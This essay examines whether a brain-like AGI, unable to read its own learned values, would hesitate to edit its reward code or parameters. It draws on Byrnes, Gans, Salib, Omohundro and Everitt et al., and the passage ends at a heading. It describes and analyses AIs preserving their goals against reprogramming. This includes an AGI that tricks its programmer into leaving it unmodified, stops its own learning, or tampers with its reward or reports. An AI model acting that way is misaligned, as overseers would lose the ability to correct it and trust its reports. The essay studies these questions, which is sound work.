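# Whether the opacity of its own learned values would deter a brain-like AGI from self-editing

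## How a brain-like AGI would come to hold its values

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical computer system that could handle any intellectual task a person can. A brain-like AGI would learn and choose by principles like those of the human brain. It would start with a built-in reward function, which is code that marks some events as good and others as bad, and would build its own model of the world from experience. It would also be software, so if it were capable enough, it could self-edit, which means deliberately changing its own reward function, learned parameters or rules for learning.

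Whether a brain-like AGI would edit itself freely is an open question. One argument for expecting it to hesitate is that its values would depend on a huge set of learned numbers that nobody, including the AGI, can simply read, so an edit that looked harmless might change those values. Judging this argument requires knowing how those numbers would come to encode the AGI's values.

Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. Much of the thinking about what one would be like comes from Steven Byrnes, whom Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes as a physicist turned AI safety researcher. He first published his series of posts on the subject in early 2022, and it is also available as a preprint, *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. In January 2026 he revised the whole series and summarised the changes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*. He reluctantly estimates that superintelligent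 brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, but adds that it could be more or less.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its output is useless early in life and becomes useful only through experience. In *Two subsystems* (2026), the third post of the series, he puts more than 90% of the brain's volume on the learning side, including the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. He calls the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It carries out instructions from the genome. He compares these instructions to business logic in software, such as the code in a tax program that attaches an extra form if the client lives in Texas. For example, the genome's instructions include getting goosebumps when cold. When the body is under-nourished, they produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex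 for getting food, and cut back on growth and fertility.

In a brain-like AGI, the counterpart of the Steering Subsystem is the reward code, a short piece of code that programmers write to issue reward signals. Byrnes thinks that the brain runs a variant of model-based reinforcement learning that no one has invented yet. In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward; "model-based" means that it also tries out plans in a model of its surroundings before acting on them. The reward determines what the program becomes good at. The same algorithm will master chess or Go depending on which game earns it points, and Byrnes suggests, admitting that he oversimplifies, that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards high social status.

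An AGI's programmers could put whatever they liked in its reward code. Byrnes expects them to include something like curiosity, since a system that knows nothing needs an incentive to explore. They might also add a reward with no precedent in any animal, such as one for increasing a company's bank balance. Byrnes considers social drives optional. These are the parts of the reward code that respond to other minds, such as a reward for a friend's pleasure or for other people's approval. His main evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths reason, plan and use language well, although their social instincts seem to differ greatly from most people's. He infers that general intelligence does not require such drives, and he expects AGIs to lack them unless someone works out how they function in the brain and persuades developers to install them. An AGI that could consider editing its social drives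 would therefore be a special case, because its developers would have had to install those drives deliberately.

This account rests on a stronger claim, that every human desire, including the desire for justice or compassion, comes directly or indirectly from the reward function. Byrnes gives several reasons. One is that with its reward permanently set to zero, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero would emit random outputs forever and never take up a moral cause. This seems sound, but it concerns only one kind of algorithm. Another is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociality. This is evidence about rodents, and Byrnes is extrapolating when he expects the same to hold for people, including for their sense of justice.

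This account is one researcher's hypothesis, and neuroscientists and psychologists disagree about it. The Asterisk essay praises it as a remarkable synthesis, but its author had proposed a similar idea in 2016, that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain, so the praise is not an independent test. In a roundup he calls a caricature, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable ally. Byrnes expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, whose tradition holds that the mind comes with innate, specialised modules. If they are right, a faithful copy of the brain's design would hold some of its concepts in known places from the start, which would make it somewhat easier to read than Byrnes expects.

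He also distinguishes brain-like AGI from the large language models behind today's chatbots. In *The technical alignment problem* (2026), the tenth post, he calls the two "profoundly different algorithm classes" and warns against extrapolating from one to the other. He argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly by imitating what people have written, whereas a brain-like AGI would get them by planning and learning in pursuit of reward. The distinction is arguably less sharp than he suggests, because developers now also train language models with reinforcement learning. Still, on his account, an experiment on a chatbot can bear on brain-like AGI only by analogy.

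### From a friend's smile to a desire

The reward code is short and crude, and it has no access to everyday concepts, such as Byrnes's examples of grades, debt, popularity and soy sauce. Those concepts belong to the world model, the learned, unlabelled store that the AGI uses to understand its surroundings and itself. People therefore have no innate drive to get out of debt. Someone who wants to must have acquired that desire during life, when something connected the concept of debt to their innate drives.

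In Byrnes's scheme, a learned value function scores whatever thought or plan the AGI is entertaining. The score is a guess at how much reward the thought will lead to. If it is high, the AGI keeps the thought in mind, develops it and may act on it; otherwise, the AGI drops the thought and tries another.

Suppose an AGI has a social drive that rewards it when a friend is pleased. It finds an expensive mistake in its friend Ana's tax return, Ana smiles, and the reward code fires. (Nobody yet knows how to write code that detects a friend's pleasure. The human brainstem has something like a built-in detector for faces, but a friend's pleasure is far subtler than a face.) At that moment, the concepts of Ana, the tax return and helping are active in the AGI's world model. Credit assignment then raises the value function's score for those concepts. Byrnes thinks that, to a first approximation, this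 process simply credits whatever thought is active when the reward arrives.

He likens the process to temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. Its textbook form, with thoughts in the place of the usual "states", is:

V(thought) ← V(thought) + α × [ r + γ × V(next thought) − V(thought) ]

V is the current score, r is the reward just received, α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and γ is a discount on whatever comes next. Suppose the thought of helping Ana starts with a score of 0, each smile brings a reward of 1, α is 0.1, and nothing else of value follows. The first smile raises the score to 0.1, and the tenth brings it to about 0.65. If the AGI usually offers its help before giving it, the γ term also passes part of the score to the thought of offering, even though no reward ever arrived at that moment.

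Some weeks later, the AGI is planning its afternoon, and one of the plans it considers includes helping Ana. The value function scores that plan above the others, so the AGI carries it out, even though nobody has smiled yet. The AGI wants to help Ana, and Byrnes means "wants" in the everyday sense that applies to people. Its learned values are all the things it cares about in this way, as determined by the learned value function acting on the world model.

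A learning system can easily assign credit to the wrong thing. If Tessa punches someone in the stomach, Byrnes writes, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin Jessa, the victim will afterwards flinch at the sight of Jessa. Superstitions arise in much the same way. Even without such mistakes, the same history of rewards can fit several different values. If an AGI was rewarded each of the ten times Ana smiled, it might have come to value Ana's welfare, the sight of her smile, being the one who causes it, or the reward signal itself. Similarly, Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying is hard to tell apart from a penalty for getting caught lying. These possible values have different implications only in situations the AGI has not met before, where the value function has to extrapolate by matching pieces of the new thought to old ones. Reading all of the reward code would therefore not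 reveal which of these values the AGI had ended up with.

### Learning that does not stop

The value function starts out random, so the AGI has no real values at first. It acquires them only because credit assignment keeps changing the scores. Companies normally train a chatbot first and then leave its parameters fixed while people use it. The brain learns continually, and Byrnes holds that any truly "brain-like" system would too, so the algorithm that formed the AGI's values in training would keep adjusting them for as long as the AGI ran.

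One consequence is value drift, a change in learned values through ordinary continued learning rather than deliberate editing. Byrnes compares the AGI to a newly sworn-in president who sincerely means to stay honest. The president can give the bank passwords to an incorruptible accountant and keep in touch with a blunt old friend. These measures may help, but nothing the president does today guarantees what the president will want in six years.

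An AGI's values can change even if the scores stay the same, because values attach to concepts, and the AGI may revise or abandon those concepts. A believer whose main goal is to get into heaven loses the object of that goal if they stop believing in heaven. Byrnes describes an AGI whose goal is to do what its human wants. At first it models that human simply, as a single rational agent, but it later learns that people have contradictory wants that shift with context. The wording of its goal may stay the same, but it is no longer clear what the goal refers to. Such a shift can come after years of reliable behaviour, because it depends on what the AGI happens to learn and when.

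Early in training, the AGI is too incompetent to interfere with how it learns. By the time it can, experience has already given it values, and it will judge any proposed change by those values. Byrnes expects that most agents in that position would rather keep the goals they have.

### What the AGI could change in itself

An AGI with access to its own files could edit its reward code, for instance by deleting its curiosity drive or a reward for other people's approval. Byrnes thinks a mature AGI would lose nothing by deleting its curiosity drive and might well gain, since by then it would look for information whenever information was useful, even without the drive. The AGI could also edit its learned parameters, the numbers that make up the world model and the value function. If it had mistakenly learned to avoid Jessa, it might try to find the numbers responsible and reset them. Finally,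 it could edit its learning rules. Setting α to zero in the value function would stop credit assignment, although the AGI's values could still shift as its world model kept changing.

People can do very little self-editing. If Byrnes is right about where drives come from, someone who wanted to be rid of envy would have to alter particular small groups of cells deep in the brain, with no way to save a copy of the brain beforehand. An AGI could copy itself, change one line in the copy, run it for a while, and delete it if the result was bad. A trial run might not reveal a change in values, but most of the mechanical obstacles that keep people from rashly editing their own brains would be gone. Developers could try to lock the files, but Byrnes does not think it realistic to keep a highly intelligent and motivated AGI from manipulating its own motivations. He points out that it could do so without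 access to the files. Since credit goes to whatever thought is active when a reward arrives, an AGI could train itself by choosing what to think about at that moment.

How well the AGI would understand an edit depends on which part the edit changes. People write reward code line by line for a purpose and name the quantities involved, and anyone who can program can follow what a given line computes. Learned parameters instead begin as random numbers, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts them towards whatever works, without anyone deciding which group of numbers will stand for Ana.

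According to Byrnes, evolution had to work around the same difficulty. A mouse runs when a dark shape expands above it, because the shape is often a bird. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn a pattern for such shapes. But because the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold that pattern, so it cannot wire them to the circuit for running away. Mice therefore have a separate detector in the brainstem, wired in from birth. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes sight in both the visual cortex and the brainstem.

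He grants that people might, given enough time, work out what any single entry in an AGI's world model means. But they might fail, since some knowledge is hard to describe, like the many small habits of judgement that make a salesman charming. There would also be millions of entries, and they would keep changing while the AGI ran. An AGI trying to interpret its own world model would face the same difficulties, though it might work faster and more patiently than a human team.

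Opacity is the AGI's inability to read its learned values from its parameters or predict how an edit would change them. It comes in degrees, and having some readable parts, such as the reward code, reduces it only a little. For example, the AGI could find the line of reward code that responds to Ana's smile and know exactly what it computes, but not know which of its current attachments developed from it.

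## The argument that an AGI has an alignment problem of its own

Suppose the AGI that likes helping Ana is considering deleting the line of reward code that responds to her smile. Because its values are opaque to it, it cannot tell what would happen to them once the rewards stopped. Its builders had much the same difficulty when they wrote the line. Researchers call the builders' difficulty the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An AGI that edits itself acts as its own maker, so it arguably faces the same problem and might put off the edit until it has solved it.

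The argument for this has five premises:

1. The AGI judges a proposed edit by the values it has now, and it wants to keep those values.
2. Those values sit in a learned model that the AGI cannot read.
3. An edit may therefore change them in ways that the AGI cannot predict.
4. By the AGI's present values, the expected loss from such a change is greater than the expected gain from the edit.
5. The AGI sees this and acts on it.

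If all five hold, the AGI does not edit itself until it is capable of self-alignment, which means changing itself and verifying that the values it meant to keep have survived.

Premise 1 describes goal preservation, an agent's tendency to protect its present goals because a future self with other goals would not pursue them. An AGI that wants Ana to do well has a reason to keep wanting it, even if it isn't attached to its values for their own sake, because a later self that was indifferent to her would not help her. Premises 2 and 3 introduce opacity. Without them, the AGI could look up what an edit would do to its values before deciding whether to make it. Premise 4 is a comparison that can be true of one edit and false of another, and the argument gives the AGI no reason to avoid an edit for which it is false. The argument needs premise 5 because an agent could satisfy the first four premises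 and still make the edit out of haste or overconfidence.

The argument came out of a debate about AI self-improvement, a much larger change than deleting one drive. In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine cleverer than any human would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". Many later accounts of AI risk assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater ability helps with almost any goal. Those who developed the argument were questioning that assumption.

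### Gans's paper-clip economy

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans put an early version of this argument into mathematical form. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paper clips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. He asks whether such an AI would want to acquire that much power.

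In his model, people differ in strength, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and anyone can seize everything that a weaker person owns. The AI starts at 0. If it raises its strength to y, it pays a cost c(y) and takes the property of everyone below y. Writing f(s) for what a person of strength s owns, the AI has this much left for making clips:

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

The AI gains from more strength as long as f(y) is greater than c′(y), meaning that the next person up owns more than the AI would have to spend to overpower them. If that is true for everyone, up to the strongest person, the AI ends up with everything.

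Gans first has the AI gain strength by its own efforts, then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with narrower goals, and that gaining power requires an AI specialised in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paper-clip AI and would use whatever it seized, including the paper-clip AI's resources, to become stronger still. The paper-clip AI would get no paper clips if it switched the specialist on and some if it did not, so it leaves the specialist off. It would still switch on an AI that researched better ways of making clips, because a research AI could not take anything from it.

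Gans doubts that the paper-clip AI could design a specialist whose goal was to hand the resources over. He argues that the specialist could never be certain that its maker would not need more power later, so it would keep accumulating power instead of shutting down. The argument is informal, made outside the model, and depends on the specialist weighing remote possibilities in a particular way.

Opacity plays no part in Gans's argument, because the paper-clip AI knows exactly what the specialist would want. It refrains from creating the specialist because the specialist would want something else and be strong enough to get it. Gans's model therefore has counterparts for the wish to keep one's goal, the expected loss and the foresight to avoid it, but none for premises 2 and 3. His version of premise 4 is also unusually easy to satisfy, because the loss is certain and total. An AGI that deletes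 a line of its own reward code creates no rival, so very little of the model applies to it.

Gans acknowledges the gap near the end of his paper, where he asks whether an AI that improves by reprogramming itself could commit the AI it becomes to its original goal. He says his paper cannot answer this. If the AI could make that commitment, his reassuring result would fail, and the AI would again take everything.

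### From rivalry to uncertainty

Writers on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk, have made versions of the argument that rest on uncertainty rather than economics. The post *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* starts from the premise that people do not know how to align a very intelligent AI. An AI about as intelligent as a person would realise that it did not know how either. Since it could not guarantee that an improved version would share its goals, it would not improve itself. The post concludes that a misaligned AI could not improve itself rapidly unless it could also solve alignment.

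That conclusion is too strong, because "would not do" does not follow from "cannot guarantee". A commenter on the post points out that an agent willing to accept no risk at all would be paralysed. The inference also needs premise 4, that this particular risk is too large for this particular gain. Another commenter recalls, but could not find, a passage from years earlier in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people would refuse an update they knew would make them evil. As the commenter remembers it, Yudkowsky also wondered whether an AI could be similarly unwilling to become more intelligent at the cost of its alignment. But refusing an update known to be corrupting requires only premise 1, whereas the opacity argument concerns updates whose effect is unknown.

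A second post, *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, is more tentative and describes itself as brainstorming. It suggests that an AGI afraid of "goal drift" might offer to work on the problem with people in exchange for some of what it wants. The post calls this plan probably horrible, partly because the AGI's problem may be easier than the human one. The AGI might then solve its own problem first and lose its main restraint.

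A reply to the post gives a reason why the AGI's alignment problem might be easier than the one its human builders faced. Every learning system has inductive biases, which determine how it generalises from past examples to new cases. A machine-learning system's biases are probably closer to those of another such system than to a human's. An AGI that wants its edited self to generalise as it does therefore starts with an advantage that its builders lacked.

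A third post, *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM* ("FOOM" is forum slang for runaway self-improvement), asks whether the usual reasons for thinking alignment is hard assume an AI very unlike the human brain. If they do, they might not apply to an AI changing itself. Part of the difficulty humans face surely does come from that unlikeness, but an AGI would be nearly identical before and after a one-line edit, so it could discount that part. According to one reply, an AGI could also model itself, inspect itself closely and experiment on copies of itself more easily than people can. It would still be unable to read its own values, and the argument that it has an alignment problem has to rest on that.

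### Salib's metal-bending AI

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, made the fullest case that unreadable goals would deter an AI from improving itself. He wrote the first version of his paper, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, in May 2023, and Lawfare published it a year later. Salib (2024) credits Gans with the only earlier academic paper to examine formally whether an AI would have an incentive to improve itself. He objects to two of Gans's assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating specialists, and that it cannot solve alignment.

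People who try to align an AI have to write down a goal that captures what they want and get the AI to learn that goal instead of something close to it. In the podcast *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), Salib compares writing the goal to drafting a manager's employment contract, which can never list everything the company's owners want done. An AI that improves itself seems to be spared this work, because its objective function, the code that scored its behaviour in training, already exists and the AI can copy it exactly.

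Salib first shows that giving a successor a plain copy of an AI's objective can backfire. If the objective gives an AI credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, an improved successor with a copy of that objective gets credit only for its own clips and has a reason to push its maker aside. The two could avoid this by sharing a single running instance of the objective. The AI could also avoid it through a form of self-editing, retraining itself on new data to become the improved version, so that there is never more than one of them.

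Retraining removes the rivalry but not what Salib calls goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the rewarded goal in training. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it makes them all by bending metal. The AI may come to value bending metal, since doing so earns a reward every time. Its behaviour in training would look the same whether it valued making paper clips or bending metal. The difference would appear only with something like a plastic clip, which fully meets the objective but has no value to an AI that cares about bending metal.

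Now the AI gives an improved version of itself exactly the same objective. The improved version looks for more efficient methods and discovers that it can cast clips instead of bending them. Casting brings large rewards, so it comes to value casting. This is progress by the objective function, but a disaster by the values of the original AI, which cared about bending, because the improved version casts metal that it could have bent. The original could read its objective and copied it faithfully, but that did not preserve what it cared about.

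To preserve its love of bending, the AI would have to find it among its parameters. Salib describes learned goals as spread chaotically across billions of parameters, and concludes that an AI would have to solve much the same interpretability problem that its human makers face. He adds that this is true of current machine learning but not necessarily of every possible AI. It would probably be true of a brain-like AGI, whose world model is also learned from scratch. The gap Salib describes between an AI's objective and its learned goal corresponds to the gap between a brain-like AGI's reward code and its learned values. Steven Byrnes makes the same distinction in *The technical alignment problem*, where "inner alignment" means that the score an AGI gives to an imagined plan accurately reflects the innate drives the plan would trigger.

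Salib supports this step with an experiment on a simple video game. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key, and in training there were always more chests than keys. They then moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The experiment shows that an AI can learn a different goal from the one its developers reward, but it does not show that an AI's learned goal will change when the AI retrains itself, which premise 3 requires.

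Salib also gives three reasons to expect misgeneralization in highly capable AIs generally. First, many goals fit the same rewards, so a learner is likely to learn a goal other than the one it is being trained for first, and once it has invested in that goal, it may find continuing more efficient than starting again. Second, concrete goals are easier to plan around. Food, for example, is a better guide to what to do in the morning than the number of one's eventual descendants. Third, developers discard AIs that visibly pursue the reward itself.

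When an AI edits itself, that last point makes his argument weaker for retraining than for training a new version from scratch. A version trained from scratch could easily end up with different values, but one that continues from the AI's present parameters starts out valuing metal-bending and, if early goals tend to persist, may well keep doing so. Retraining is still risky, because strong rewards for casting could change what it values over time.

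### Which changes carry the risk

An AI could also improve itself without further training. A commenter on Salib's shorter Alignment Forum version says that if they were a mind running on a computer, they would happily accept faster processors and more memory, and might attach a calculator or a search engine to their brain before changing its core algorithms. Salib agrees that such changes are less dangerous, though he cites Bostrom's view that a very large increase in speed could alter a mind's priorities. He then suggests that "self-improvement" should mean improvement that could plausibly cause unplanned changes in an AI's goals.

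This concession narrows the thesis considerably. If "self-improvement" covers only changes that endanger an AI's goals, the claim that AIs would avoid it leaves open how much they could improve in other ways. Salib expects the safer methods to bring smaller gains, but he does not show that they would.

Commenters on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* disagree about whether an AI could tell which parts of itself are safe to edit. One says it is much easier to identify parts that do not affect values than to locate the values precisely. Another asks how anyone could know that a part is safe without knowing where the values are. Both points have merit, since an AI can be fairly confident that a new memory chip contains none of its values but much less confident about a block of learned parameters. Neither position helps an AGI that wants to delete a social drive, because its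 social drives helped to form its values.

### From building a better AI to editing a drive

Deleting a drive is a smaller change than anything Gans or Salib considers. It removes a few lines of reward code and leaves the world model and the learned value function unchanged. Immediately afterwards, the AGI would give the thought of helping Ana the same score as before. That score could fall only through later learning without those rewards.

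The edit also reverses Salib's example, in which the AI keeps its objective and loses its values. The AGI would change part of its objective and hope to keep its values. If an AI's objective does not fully determine its values, the AGI might lose its values even with its reward code intact, or keep them after changing it. Salib's reasoning makes the effect of deleting a drive uncertain, but does not show that it would be large.

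The stakes are different too. In Gans's model, the loss comes from a stronger competitor that takes everything. An AGI that edits one of its own drives faces no such competitor, and would lose only the pursuit of whatever it cares about now but would not care about after the edit. That loss could be large if it stopped caring about Ana's welfare, and very small if it stopped enjoying compliments. Gans's AI also had more to gain, since it could have had the world's resources, while an AGI that removed its craving for approval might only become less distracted. The paper-clip examples therefore don't establish whether premise 4 holds for drives.

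Editing oneself is in one respect riskier than building another AI. An AI that builds a separate successor keeps its old values and can notice if something has gone wrong. An AGI that edits itself in place leaves no one with its old values to check the result, so if the edit makes it indifferent to Ana, it will already be indifferent to her when it assesses the change.

One of Salib's readers suggested that an AI could proceed in small steps, check each one, and restore a backup if necessary. Salib replied that an AI with changed goals would not want to go back, and that an AI takes the same risk whether it creates a successor or modifies itself. His reply holds if the changed AI controls the backup, but not if the unedited AGI tries the edit on a copy that it can still delete. During such a trial, the AGI would again be separate from the system it had made, though it would have to judge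 the copy's values by how the copy behaved.

### People build AI they cannot align

One objection to the whole argument is that humans are building powerful AI even though they do not know how to align it and many of them understand the danger. Salib himself opens with the fact that the chief executives of all three major AI companies signed a statement in May 2023 calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and he notes that leading American firms have kept developing AI quickly. One commenter on *If alignment is hard then so is self improvement* observes that if understanding the risk were enough to stop every agent, nobody would need to worry about humans building unaligned AI. Another suggests that an AI might be as overconfident as people are.

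The rejoinder is an objection to premise 5. Someone who makes it can accept that an agent wants to keep its values, cannot predict what a change would do and stands to lose more than it gains, and still deny that the agent will hold back. Salib notes that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, could explain why an AI might fear a more capable AI. But an agent can explain a danger without being deterred by it, as the signatories of the statement did.

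Salib attributes much of the human behaviour to an arms race, in which each developer expects others to continue if it stops. If so, the developers may not be acting against their own judgement. When holding back would not prevent the danger, going ahead can be the better bet, and premise 4 fails instead. Salib thinks AIs might escape such races more easily than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they could prove their intentions by showing one another their code. He concedes in a footnote that the others would have to understand the relevant code, which may be hard. It would be hard for AGIs with opaque values, so the opacity that is supposed to make each of them cautious would also make it harder for them to trust one another to hold back.

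Race pressure would matter less for most edits to social drives. Deleting a wish for approval might bring no competitive advantage, although an AGI slowed down by its concern for others could face some pressure to drop that concern if its rivals had none. The comparison with human developers is also loose because people who build an AI keep their own values, whatever the AI turns out to want. Their willingness to risk building one with the wrong values is therefore weak evidence about how an agent would treat a risk to its own values.

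## Whether the AGI would want to keep the values it has

An agent that did not mind losing its values would have no reason to fear an edit whose effects it could not predict. The best-known argument that an AI would mind is in *The basic AI drives*, where the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. An agent is more likely to get the outcome it wants if its future self is still working towards it, so a change of goals usually looks like a loss when judged by its present utility function.

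Exceptions arise when others respond to an agent's goals, because the agent can then gain by changing them. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, criminal AIs agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid being locked up. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) mention an agent that makes itself always honour contracts so that others will deal with it more readily. In both cases, the agents use their existing values to decide to give some of them up. Premise 1 is that the AGI judges an edit by its present values and that it wants to keep those values. These examples show that the first claim can be true without the second.

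Omohundro also expected advanced systems to want clear goals. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagines a chess program that should also play checkers and has to decide how much each game matters. A utility function would settle this by putting both games on one scale. A brain-like AGI would start without such a function and have only the scores that its learned value function gives to particular thoughts. Writing out its values as a utility function and acting on that instead would be a very large edit. Because its values are opaque, the AGI could not be sure that the function matched what it had cared about, so its wish to clarify its goals would conflict with its wish to protect them.

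### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into a theorem and looked for the cases where it fails. Their agent can rewrite itself at every step. Each action has one part that affects the world and another that sets the agent's next utility function or its next policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. They compare three ways in which such an agent might calculate the value Q of an action. In slightly simplified notation:

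Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u′(h′) + γ × V(h′, π) ]

Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π) ]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[ u(h′) + γ × V(h′, π′) ]

Here h is everything that has happened so far, a is the action, and h′ is the history after the action takes effect. The agent's present utility function is u, which scores each moment from 0 to 1, and its present policy is π. The action installs the utility function u′ and the policy π′. E is an average over what the agent thinks might happen, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ again discounts the future. The hedonistic agent calculates V with whatever utility function it will have at each later step, while the other two agents use u throughout.

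Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the example, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the original utility function assigns 0.6 per move to good play and 0.1 to careless play. The discounted total over all future moves is then 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 for good play and 1 for careless play.

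The hedonistic agent scores its future with the new function, which gives every move a 1, for the highest possible total of 10, so it types the command. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing well whatever it types, so it values both options at 6 and might type the command by accident. The realistic agent foresees that it would stop trying to win if every move earned the maximum score. It values typing the command at 1 and not typing it at 6, so it leaves its utility function alone.

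Only the realistic agent protects its present goals, because only it predicts how an edit would change its behaviour and judges that behaviour by its current utility function. The theorem shows that every later policy this agent adopts will still be optimal by its original utility function. The agent can still edit itself in harmless ways, for instance to calculate faster. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since that would change what the agent sees while leaving its utility function the same.

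### What the theorem assumes

The 2018 review lists three conditions for the result. The agent must plan with a model of the world and judge the futures it predicts by its current utility function. It must be able to predict how an edit would affect its later behaviour. And its utility function must not favour self-editing. Many learning programs fail at least one of these conditions. Some learn which actions lead to reward without predicting futures. Q-learning, a standard method, assumes that all its later choices will be the best available, so it ignores the chance that an edit will make them worse. A program that learns its utility function might learn one that favours edits.

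The condition about prediction is a serious problem for the opacity argument. According to premises 2 and 3, the AGI cannot predict what an edit would do to its values, but the theorem that best supports premise 1 applies only to agents that can. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this ability, and they call relaxing the assumption an important next step.

In a rough analysis, a realistic agent does not know which policy an edit would install and has to average over several possibilities. The agent in the theorem already has the best possible policy, so under the same uncertainty it would have nothing to gain and would refuse any opaque edit that carried even a slight risk of a worse policy. A real AGI would be far from optimal and could gain a lot, so wanting to keep its values would not be enough to make it refuse.

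Wanting to keep its current values could lead the AGI to edit itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. A brain-like AGI's values would drift as it learned, so the more it cared about keeping them, the more reason it would have to interfere with its own learning rules.

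### Which kind a brain-like AGI would be

A brain-like AGI would only score thoughts with its learned value function, without calculating any of the three formulas. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes describes how this could still lead it to preserve its goals. An AGI that wants to cure cancer sees its programmer open her laptop. It considers letting her reprogram it, foresees that it would then not cure cancer, and drops the idea because it scores badly. It then considers tricking her into leaving it alone, which scores well. This AGI behaves like a realistic agent, since it predicts what its edited self would do and judges the result by what it wants now.

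It does so only because the thought it scored included the consequence. If the thought had stopped at "improve myself", the value function would have had to score it mostly by its resemblance to earlier thoughts. Improving oneself resembles studying, practising and fixing mistakes, all of which have probably brought rewards many times. The thought could therefore feel good before the AGI had pictured any particular edit or what that edit might do to its concern for Ana. An AGI that acted at that moment would be like the ignorant agent.

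A good score would also lead the AGI to keep developing the thought, so it might soon add "and then I might stop caring about Ana". Even then, the warning would be vague because the AGI's values are opaque to it. Failing to cure cancer resembles other failures, which the value function has learned to score badly, but an unspecified change in values resembles very little that has ever brought a penalty. The AGI could therefore know that an edit was risky and still be barely deterred by the thought of the risk.

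Past edits could make self-editing more attractive to the AGI. Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, thinks an AGI whose reward function had changed many times would not learn to welcome such changes, because at any given time it would want to protect its current desires about the future. He sees no process by which past changes could make it accept new ones, but his own account of credit assignment seems to supply such a process. If ten earlier edits each made the AGI's work go better and a reward soon followed, the score for self-editing would rise, just as the score for helping Ana did. Foresight might still lead the AGI to reject a particular edit, but it would have to outweigh the AGI's initial attraction to the idea.

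A brain-like AGI that had learned to want the reward signal itself could also end up looking like the hedonistic agent. Byrnes notes that it would want to preserve that desire while rewriting its reward function to return an infinite reward. The outcome resembles the chess player's, but the AGI would have reached it by judging the edit with its present desire, as a realistic agent does. Goal preservation thus protects an AGI's learned values and not its reward code. An AGI that cares about Ana has a reason to keep the line of reward code that responds to her smile only if it thinks the line helps keep it caring about her.

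### Wanting to want something

An AGI could judge edits by its wishes about its own wants, as well as by what it wants from the world. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI whose designers intend it to obey the law. It might or might not value obeying the law. It might also value, or dislike, being an AGI that values obeying the law. Philosophers call this kind of attitude a second-order preference. An AGI that valued obeying the law but disliked having that value would have a motive to change itself.

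Byrnes expects an AGI's desires and its second-order preferences, meaning its preferences about those desires, to agree by default, which would lead it to preserve its goals. For example, the main effect of wanting to obey the law is obeying it. If the AGI already wants to obey the law, means-end reasoning will make having that desire seem good too.

In people the two levels often conflict. Someone can crave sweets and wish they did not, or dislike homework and wish they liked it. Byrnes attributes most such wishes to a social drive he calls Approval Reward, which rewards people when someone they like or admire thinks well of them and, by generalisation, when they imagine this. A desire can therefore feel shameful or admirable because of how it would look to a friend, even if nobody ever finds out about it. On this account, people endorse roughly the desires that would impress their friends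 and idols.

Second-order preferences that come from Approval Reward don't particularly push an agent to keep its desires as they are. If a person's friends admire people who grow and change, the person will want to change too. Byrnes therefore expects AGIs without Approval Reward to have a strong drive to preserve their goals, and AGIs with it to have a weaker one. This poses a problem for the opacity argument when the edit concerns a social drive, because an AGI that has a desire for approval it could delete would also be among the AGIs least inclined to keep all their present values.

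Byrnes qualifies this by saying that Approval Reward also gives people a desire to impress real people in the future. Because that desire concerns the future, it tends to preserve itself as any other goal would. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) also describes Sympathy Reward, the reward a person gets from a friend's pleasure, which he thinks leads to a wish for other people to be happy. That wish should tend to preserve itself too, so an AGI with both drives might firmly protect its concern for Ana's welfare while being willing to revise its picture of the sort of AGI it ought to be. All this depends on a theory of human motivation that Byrnes supports mainly with everyday examples, and the brain circuit behind it is still a hypothesis.

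### An AGI ashamed of its envy

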